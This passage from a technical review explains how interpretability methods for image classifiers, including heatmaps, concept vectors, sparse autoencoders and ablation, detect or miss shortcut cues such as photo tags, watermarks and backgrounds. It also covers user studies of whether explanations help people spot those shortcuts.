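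The LRP heatmaps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier were brightest in the lower left corner, where the researchers found a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures. The test pictures had the tags too, so the problem did not show in the classifier's accuracy. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

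The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse that the Fisher vector classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output. These edits confirmed what the heatmaps had suggested, that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses.

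Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so the researchers also developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them automatically. It calculates a heatmap for every picture with a given label, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, and groups similar ones. It estimates the number of distinct groups by finding a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the similarities between heatmaps. A person then examines each group.

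For horses it found four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other things found at riding events in another. In the remaining two they highlighted the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this mainly confirmed that the method could find it without help.

It also found that the neural network had learned to use filled-in borders as a cue for aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 labels by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had filled out other pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

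### Inputs that cancel noise

The tag affected the classifier's output and also helped to predict the label. These don't always go together. Suppose a model has two inputs:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *s* + *n* and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *n*.

The signal *s* is +1 for a sheep and −1 for anything else. The noise *n* is unrelated to the label and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. For instance, *x*<sub>1</sub> could be the brightness of a patch containing the animal, which depends on both the animal and the light, and *x*<sub>2</sub> could be the brightness of a bare wall in the same light.

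A rule based on *x*<sub>1</sub> alone gets 69% of labels right, and one based on *x*<sub>2</sub> alone gets 50%, the same as guessing. But the best linear model subtracts *x*<sub>2</sub> from *x*<sub>1</sub> and is always right, since *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> = *s*. Statisticians call *x*<sub>2</sub> a suppressor, because it removes noise from another input.

For a sheep with *n* = 3, *x*<sub>1</sub> is 4, *x*<sub>2</sub> is 3 and the score is 1. The gradients are 1 and −1, and basic relevance propagation gives 4 and −3. A heatmap that shows the absolute values of these numbers will mark the wall about as strongly as the animal. Anyone who reads bright areas of the heatmap as evidence for the label would wrongly conclude that sheep tend to appear near bright or dark walls.

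Changing the input doesn't show whether the model is using a shortcut either. Setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to zero moves the score from 1 to 4, so the model does rely on it, but it isn't a shortcut because the wall has no correlation with the label. To identify a shortcut, a developer has to check in the data whether *x*<sub>2</sub> differs between pictures with and without sheep.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested a range of explanation methods on artificial data of this kind. LIME, LRP and SHAP (which averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the others) all assigned the suppressor some importance. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derived exact formulas for a two-input problem and found that most of the methods it studied give the suppressor a nonzero score when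 the two inputs share noise.

It is unclear how often this matters for photographs, and the 2021 paper calls the practical effect hard to estimate. The methods are not necessarily at fault, because marking the suppressor is correct if a developer wants to know which inputs affect the output. It becomes an error when the developer uses the heatmap to find out which inputs predict the label.

### Heatmaps of random networks

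A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks could memorise their training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

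The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Those from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed even when every parameter was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. The heatmaps from these two guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model.

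Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two, gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed almost immediately. The multiplication copies the structure of the picture into the heatmap, so a map can look convincing whatever the network has learned. This also matters for LRP, because in some simple networks one version of LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input.

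*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the test depends on the pictures. If the only object in a picture is a bird, the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both outline the bird. The paper used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these pictures, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. However, telling two objects apart is easier than finding out which property of a sheep or its surroundings a network uses.

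Passing the test also proves little, because a heatmap can depend on the parameters and still misrepresent what the model uses. A program that turned the parameters into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new kind of model, found that randomising the parameters changed the heatmaps a good deal, and took this as a sign that they show what the model uses.

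### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black picture:

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *φ<sub>j</sub>* = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

An attribution method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover LIME or Grad-CAM.

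The problem arises even with a single input, such as the brightness of a patch, which runs from 0 (black, the baseline) to 1. Suppose the patch has a brightness of 0.8 and two models both give a "sheep" score of 0.6. In model A, the score rises from 0 to 0.6 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. In model B, the score stays at 0 until brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at full brightness. A complete method must attribute 0.6 to the patch in both cases. But brightening the patch slightly, to 0.9, leaves A's score unchanged and raises B's to 0.8.

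The theorem extends this to any two patterns of behaviour near the picture. Suppose a user wants to decide from a heatmap whether small changes to a patch affect the output. Let specificity be the chance of correctly answering "no" and sensitivity the chance of correctly answering "yes", each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

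The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of small changes the user is asking about, as a black picture normally does. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to behave in any chosen way near the picture and to compensate further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but simple linear models don't, and the methods work for simple linear models.

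The theorem is about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on networks trained on three standard sets of small pictures. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, and so did LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover. But the experiment tested single pixels, whereas people read heatmaps by region, so it is weaker evidence about a highlighted region such as a field than about a single highlighted pixel.

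*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution by scoring groups of inputs. It proves that scores for separate inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that group scores can succeed. In the LIME example, a group score could show that the second network needs either the sheep or the grass.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. In their example, reliably detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels takes about 20,000 runs. A narrower question can take far fewer. Two runs are enough to find out what happens when gravel replaces the grass in one photograph.

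### Conspicuous marks

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual lesson of the horse tag. They suspected that a tag might be bright in a heatmap simply because it stands out in the picture. To test this, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos, another had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks.

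The first group of networks did learn a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures with the same link between watermark and label as in training, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If heatmaps reveal shortcuts, the watermark should have been much brighter in these networks' heatmaps than in the others'.

In every group, the watermarked area scored about twice the average for the picture. When the researchers removed the watermark, the same area scored about the average. The table compares the networks trained with an informative watermark and those trained with an uninformative one. It shows how much of the variation in the area's score came from the presence of the watermark in the test picture, and how much came from the kind of training.

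| Method | Watermark present or absent (%) | Informative or uninformative in training (%) | Effect of the watermark on the score with reversed colour values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61 | 2 | Raised it |
| Integrated Gradients | 70 | 2 | Lowered it |
| Gradient SHAP | 68 | 2 | Lowered it |
| LRP, *ε* rule | 70 | 3 | Lowered it |
| LRP, *αβ* rule | 67 | 3 | Raised it |

For the last column, the researchers stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but with three of the five methods the watermark now lowered the area's score instead of raising it. Their scores evidently depended on the size of the numbers used to store the picture.

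This is strong evidence against reading a bright mark as evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show that heatmaps are unrelated to the model. Clark and colleagues measured only the size of each score, not its sign, and in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues the signs were what changed when the parameters did. Clark and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the watermark's link to the label, not with its effect on each network's output. Even the networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when watermarks appeared, with AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.85 in one test, so some of the brightness may reflect a real effect on the output. The study used one network design and didn't include LIME or Grad-CAM.

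The watermark study does not overturn the horse-tag finding, which rests on removing and adding the tag. Salience alone also would not explain why the neural network's heatmaps did not highlight the tag in the same photographs, although the two classifiers needed different versions of LRP. The study does cast doubt on whether a heatmap alone would have been enough to establish the finding.

### Automated audits

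One response is to compare heatmaps across many pictures and several models. If a mark is highlighted only because it stands out in the picture, it should be highlighted for every model.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) use a separate program to find and name the regions of each picture, such as "rock" or "person", then average the heatmap scores for each name. A tag gets one average score, even if it appears in only a few pictures and in a different corner each time. Spectral relevance analysis groups heatmaps by position, so it could split the same tag into several groups.

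They tried this on photographs of activities that usually happen in one setting, such as climbing on rock. They trained one network on the usual settings and another on a mixture that included unusual ones. In the second network, the person scored higher for all three activities they examined, and the rock and water generally scored lower. Rocks are equally conspicuous in both cases, so the difference is probably due to training. The method still works only for cues that can be named, so it can't test for traces of a scanner or camera.

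Achara and colleagues designed their 2025 audit, OSCAR, for cues that people can't see. It compares the model under audit with two others: a reference model trained on data in which a sensitive attribute, such as sex, is balanced across the labels, and a model trained to predict that attribute. OSCAR divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by brightness, and combines the rankings over the whole test set. It then calculates

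*ρ* = corr(*u* − *û*, *v* − *v̂*),

where *u* is the ranking for the audited model, *v* is the ranking for the attribute model, and *û* and *v̂* are the parts of each that the reference model's ranking can predict. A high *ρ* means that the audited model and the attribute model favour the same regions for reasons the reference model doesn't share.

This removes much of the salience problem because a region that is bright in all three models' heatmaps largely cancels out. On photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measure responded to how strongly the researchers had linked the attribute to the label in training. The heatmaps that Clark and colleagues studied did poorly in this same comparison when read on their own.

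Combining all the pictures can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues made the same comparison for each picture separately and then grouped the results. They tested five collections, including Waterbirds and chest X-rays, and found that a single collection could contain several distinct patterns with different error rates. A developer could use these groups to decide which pictures to check first.

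The researchers also tested the audit by hiding the regions it linked to the real task. This made the models much less accurate, so the audit had found regions that mattered. Weakening the supposed shortcut regions inside the network while strengthening the task regions generally narrowed the accuracy gaps between groups. This is less direct evidence that the audit identified the shortcut regions correctly, because the researchers changed both at once. The audit also needs a recorded attribute to train the comparison models, so someone must first suspect a particular shortcut, such as sex, the scanner or grass.

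## Explanations in terms of concepts and internal parts

A heatmap can show that the lower half of a photograph raised the "sheep" score, but not whether the network responded to grass, the colour green or a fence. Other methods look for such properties inside the network. In some, a person chooses a concept, such as grass, and tests how it affects the output. Others split the network's internal numbers into parts, and people then work out what each part represents.

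### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known way to test a chosen concept. To test for grass, a researcher runs a set of photographs that show grass and a set of random photographs through the network, and records the internal numbers at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of numbers. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the grass examples, is the concept activation vector, *v*.

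The next step measures how fast the "sheep" score changes as the layer's numbers move in that direction:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *a*(*x*) is the layer's numbers for picture *x*, *h* computes the score from them, and ∇*h* is the gradient. Suppose the layer has only two numbers, one for grass and one for wool, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of grass and by 2 for each unit of wool. The gradient is (3, 2), the grass direction is (1, 0), and the sensitivity to grass is 3.

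The method scores a concept for a whole label by the share of the label's pictures that have a positive sensitivity. If 90 of 100 sheep photographs have one, grass scores 0.9 for "sheep". Random photographs can also produce a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the output only slightly on every picture still scores 1.

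They tested the method on networks whose cues they could check. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and varied how often the captions were wrong during training. They then removed the captions from test pictures to measure how much each network relied on them. For cabs and cucumbers, the concept scores closely matched this measurement.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement in a larger test. They hid a concept in each picture from the network, measured how much the output changed, and used the changes to rank the concepts. They then compared this ranking with the one from concept activation vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement for three networks was between 0.19 and 0.32 on faces, and between 0.03 and 0.12 on everyday scenes.

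The two procedures can be expected to disagree sometimes because they measure different things. If a network's "sheep" score levels off once the network has detected some grass, the sensitivity is zero because a little more grass makes no difference. Hiding all the grass could still make the score fall sharply. The effect of hiding the grass is closer to what a developer usually wants to know, although hiding it also leaves a hole in the picture.

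The direction may also be wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that if a cue and a real concept occur together in the examples, the vector can point to a mixture of both. Suppose most of the grass examples also contain sheep, so that the two-number layer gives a "grass" direction of (0.8, 0.6). A network that ignores grass and uses only wool has a gradient of (0, 1), but its sensitivity to "grass" would be 0.6, which is positive, for every picture. Repeating the test with new random photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the grass examples stay the same.

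### Sparse autoencoders

Concept activation vectors can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild another network's internal numbers from a few parts at a time:

*x* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b* + error.

Here *x* is the list of internal numbers for one picture, each *v* is a learned direction, each *a* is the strength of that direction in the picture, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the error while forcing most of the strengths to be zero. The autoencoder usually has many more directions than there are internal numbers, so it can give separate directions to concepts that share units because of superposition.

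The autoencoder's directions come without labels, so researchers usually look at the pictures in which a direction is strongest and name it after what they have in common. If those pictures all show sheep in fields, the name could be "sheep", "grass" or "countryside". *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes a more direct method. It switches a direction on while the vision network processes a blank white picture, and a language model describes what the network detects. Because the picture is blank, it has no sheep or fields of its own that could confuse the description.

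It is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found concepts that people would recognise. To test this, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a method from research on language models. One language model reads captions for small patches of five pictures, along with the strength of a direction in each patch, and guesses what concept the direction represents. A language model then uses that guess to predict the direction's strength in other pictures. The score measures how well these predictions match the real strengths.

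They compared this score with the usual measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the numbers and how few directions it uses at once. The usual measures did not agree with the new score or with one another, so a developer who picks the autoencoder that rebuilds the numbers most accurately cannot be sure that people will understand its directions.

### Searching ImageNet for harmful cues

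Neural networks can have thousands of internal directions, so a search for unwanted cues must narrow down what people inspect. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They looked for "harmful" cues, which are strong enough to produce a label when the object is absent. Grass would be harmful in this sense if it made a network label an empty hillside "sheep".

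They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, because pictures generated from such a network show recognisable things instead of noise. For each label, they took the 2,048 numbers that feed the last layer, multiplied each by the label's weight for it, and found the combinations, called components, that varied most across the label's training pictures. The label's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these components plus a constant. For example, a "hummingbird" score of 10 might be made up of 5 from a component for the bird, 3 from one for a bird feeder and a constant of 2.

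For each label, a labeller looked at ten components. For each component, they saw a picture generated to make it as strong as possible, the five training photographs in which it was strongest, and heatmaps for all six images. They marked the component if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted it. Each label took about 45 seconds, so all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The first labeller marked 337 components and a second rejected 15 of them, leaving 322 cues for 230 labels.

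Neuhaus and colleagues then searched nine million other photographs for ones that showed a cue without the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the label was still "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet label. Because the photographs are real, traces of editing cannot explain these errors. But the researchers kept only photographs that the networks had mislabelled, so the examples don't show how often a bird feeder causes this error.

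To test other networks, the researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 cues, choosing ones that at least two of the four networks had mislabelled. The table shows the AUC, which here is the probability that a network's score for the label is higher for a real example than for a photograph with only the cue. The last column shows the AUC after they subtracted the cue's positive contribution from the score.

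| Network | Training | AUC | AUC after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The ResNet-50's figure is low partly because the researchers used its components to select the photographs. They did not use VOLO-D5 or BEiT-L for this, so those networks' results are better evidence that different networks learn the same cues from the same pictures. Training on the larger version of ImageNet may have helped because it has separate labels for some of the cues, including bird feeders.

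Subtracting the cues lowered the ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points. However, the search covered only ten components per label and was limited to cues that work without the object. It might not detect a network that fails to recognise sheep off grass but correctly ignores empty fields.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tried to find such cues without a person looking at every label. They adapted the replacement features that Anthropic's researchers had used to trace answers in language models, and trained them to reproduce part of the computation in a vision transformer. The trained weights show how strongly each feature can influence features in later layers. They multiplied each weight by how often the two features it connects are active together, which gave them a map of connections for the whole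 model that they call a global concept circuit.

They search for spurious cues by looking for features that strongly influence a label but rarely appear in pictures of the object. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which match the cues Neuhaus and colleagues had found.

To check the map itself, the researchers set features to their average values, so that they no longer varied from picture to picture. They did this for the ten features most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet labels, and separately for randomly chosen features.

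| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Random features replaced (%) | Ten strongest replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 66 | 22 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 76 | 73 | 62 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 70 | 66 | 44 |

The strongest features clearly mattered to all three models, but this test doesn't show that the automatic search can distinguish spurious cues from legitimate ones. The evidence for that is the match with earlier findings on two labels, too few to show how many spurious cues the search misses or how many false alarms it raises.

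The search may also fail to identify grass as spurious. The method counts graffiti as spurious because it appears on few freight cars, but most photographs of sheep show grass. A feature for grass would therefore appear often with "sheep" as well as influence it strongly, and the method classifies such features as causal. Chen and colleagues combined pictures from three collections to reduce any one collection's bias, but people photograph sheep in fields for all sorts of collections.

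They had more success when they already knew which cue to look for. Using Waterbirds, they compared the features that a CLIP-based classifier used for pictures with water and with land, then replaced those it used for only one of the two. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen active features cut accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the gain depended on choosing the right ones. They report only these two groups, so the classifier may have done worse on landbirds on water.

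### Failure cases in CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for components that contribute too much to a wrong label. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 directions on the final layer of several CLIP models, allowing at most 64 to be active for each picture. They then estimated how much the match between a picture and a label would fall if one component were zero:

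*R* ≈ *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*,

where *a* is the component's strength and *y* is the match. When they actually set components to zero, starting with the highest *R*, the match fell faster than with any of the other rankings they tried.

For each ImageNet label, they calculated the usual contribution of every component on correct pictures. They then looked at other pictures that CLIP confidently matched to the same label, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After checking the flagged components by hand, they had more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

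- words with several meanings, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- written words in the picture
- spurious visual correlations.

The first two kinds come from the language in the labels, so they have little to do with backgrounds. For the fourth kind, CLIP did better matching pictures to text than when the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on the numbers it produces for each image. It did worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the picture. Larger CLIP models did better overall.

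The researchers also trained a classifier to detect melanoma from the output of a CLIP model for skin pictures. One of the classifier's most influential components was for a red hue in the background, which counted as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the pictures to check this, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random changes along the red direction, the same test lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points.

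Dreyer and colleagues changed the pictures as well as the internal numbers, which gives stronger evidence than the flagged component alone. They also found the red hue without having to suspect it first. But most of the components they extracted were hard to interpret, and those with low activity were usually the least clear.

### A concept can be present without being used

A network can detect grass without using it to label sheep, which is why last-layer retraining can work. If the last layer gives a grass channel a weight of zero, a researcher can still use that channel to tell whether a picture contains grass, but the channel doesn't affect the "sheep" score.

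Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how easily an audit can report a shortcut that a network never learned. They trained a network on skin pictures with no microscope lens visible, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a shortcut. They then audited it with pictures in which they had inserted a lens, using a standard probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a network's internal numbers. The more closely the lens's presence tracked melanoma in the audit pictures, the more importance the probe gave it, up to 12% of the total. Concept activation vectors also gave false alarms.

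Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's numbers among all the listed concepts and the label, and assigns any overlap to the strongest one. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. The lens showed up in the early layers because it was in the pictures, but this network filtered it out before the output. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of its melanoma pictures, the lens remained important all the way to the output.

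ICON still measures how concepts vary with internal numbers, without changing those numbers. Ablation is a more direct test. A researcher sets a component to zero or to its average value, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes. The calculation is the same as for reliance, except that the researcher alters the network instead of the picture. The tests on CLIP and Waterbirds used ablation.

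A fall in accuracy can also come from the disturbance itself. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of each of a network's internal blocks with its average, then made a second change of the same size by shuffling the first change's values among the channels. If the first change lowers accuracy more than the second, the content of the block must matter.

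In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines two kinds of processing block, replacing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost as much. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real replacements lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones. Without the shuffled changes for comparison, a researcher could mistake a sensitive location in a network for one that carries important information.

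### What ablation leaves open

*NeuronTune* (2025) notes that single units generally carry both spurious and relevant information, so even a well-controlled ablation may remove more than the intended concept. To check a component that seems to detect grass, a researcher can repeat the ablation on photographs of sheep on gravel. If the sheep score falls there too, the component carried something besides grass.

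*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a score for how much a single neuron depends on spurious features, and analysed both convolutional networks and vision transformers. A neuron with a high score could still carry evidence of the object. In convolutional networks, some of this mixing of object and spurious cue happens late. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) explains that many convolutional networks average each channel over the whole image just before the last layer, which can blend an object and a cue that the network had represented at separate locations.

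Backup routes cause the opposite mistake. If two units both detect grass and a later step uses whichever is stronger, removing either one changes almost nothing. A researcher who tested them separately would conclude that grass doesn't matter. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found the same problem in models that answer questions about pictures. It studied internal components that favour an answer based on general knowledge when the picture contradicts it. In one model, Qwen-VL 7B, 21 components did this. Of the answers that changed when the researchers removed the whole group, 85.5% did not change when they removed any one component alone. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one component accounted for most of the effect.

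Measuring scores as well as final answers helps, because removing single components did reduce the models' preference for the wrong answer. But researchers still have to choose which groups of components to remove, and a large network has far too many combinations to test them all.

Researchers also have to find a component before they can remove it. An autoencoder leaves part of the original numbers in its error term, and a cue could be there. Even if the autoencoder finds a direction for a particular scanner or camera, a person looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly may not see what they have in common. ICON reports how much of a layer's variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder could come from a shortcut missing from the list, or from a listed concept that the network encodes in too complicated a way for the method to detect.

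## Whether explanations help people find a shortcut

A heatmap or a list of concepts can reveal a shortcut only if the person reading it notices that something is wrong. To test whether people notice, researchers have built models with a known shortcut and shown people explanations of them.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known test comes from the paper that introduced LIME, a method that hides patches of a picture to estimate how much each one affects a classifier's output. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. The classifier was a simple linear model fitted to the outputs of an early layer of a pretrained image network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

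Twenty-seven graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again.

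| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably drew attention to the snow, but the study's design makes it hard to tell how much they helped. Twelve students had suspected the snow without them, since both of the classifier's mistakes suggested it. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the others might have noticed the snow anyway. Every student also saw a bad classifier, so losing trust was always the right response, and an explanation that made people suspicious of all models would have done just as well.

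*LIMEtree* (2020) questions LIME's explanation of a husky photograph, because LIME hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, and a patch of snow filled this way still looks like snow. But the evidence that the classifier relied on snow doesn't depend on LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the classifier to rely on snow and checked its answers on the 60 pictures.

### A controlled repeat

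Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the experiment with comparison groups. They trained a similar classifier and recruited 242 people online, without requiring any expertise. Each person saw one kind of heatmap, no heatmap, or a map of what stands out in the picture, made by a program that did not use the classifier.

People studied five pictures along with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without any heatmaps. They did this three times. The classifier was wrong on half the pictures, so anyone who simply recognised wolves would do no better than guessing. The researchers measured the usefulness of an explanation as

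utility = share predicted correctly after seeing explanations ÷ share predicted correctly without them.

The researchers ran the same test on two other tasks. In one, a network identified leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. In the other, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that people predicted correctly in the last round.

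| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map made without the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion (hides one region at a time) | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Plain gradients | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM had a utility of 84.1 ÷ 62.9 = 1.34 in the last round. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. The map made without the model didn't help, so the gain did not come from just having something extra to look at. This is better evidence than the original study provided that heatmaps can help people find a shortcut, even without training in machine learning.

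How much explanations helped also depended on the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful explanations for wolves but among the best for leaves, and no explanation helped significantly with foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows only where the evidence is. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but when the ear is highlighted on both kinds of fox, a viewer can't tell which property of the ear decided the label. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar for both labels.

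A standard technical test of heatmaps did not predict how useful they were to people. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score falls. Some of the methods that did best on it were the least useful.

### Planted cues that people may not know about

Snow is a cue that is easy to see and name. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify ten breeds of dog. In some training sets, they added either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur to every picture with one label.

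To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took pictures that it had given some other label, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = share of these pictures that now get the cue's label.

A network counted as having the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and label.

They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for SmoothGrad.

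| What they compared | Tag, hands | Tag, dogs | Blur, hands | Blur, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's heatmap and a map marking only the cue | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Heatmaps of shortcut and clean networks, cue absent | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Heatmaps of shortcut and clean networks, cue present | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The top row represents a user who knows the cue and chooses pictures that contain it. Heatmaps marked the tag fairly well but mostly failed to mark the blur. How badly they failed is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 0.84 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays.

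The middle row represents a user who has only ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that this user would not detect the shortcut from the heatmaps. Their numbers alone don't establish this, because a similarity of 0.39 is weak by their own rule, so the two networks' heatmaps looked rather different. But a developer usually has no clean copy of the network to compare it with, so a difference helps only if the heatmap looks wrong by itself.

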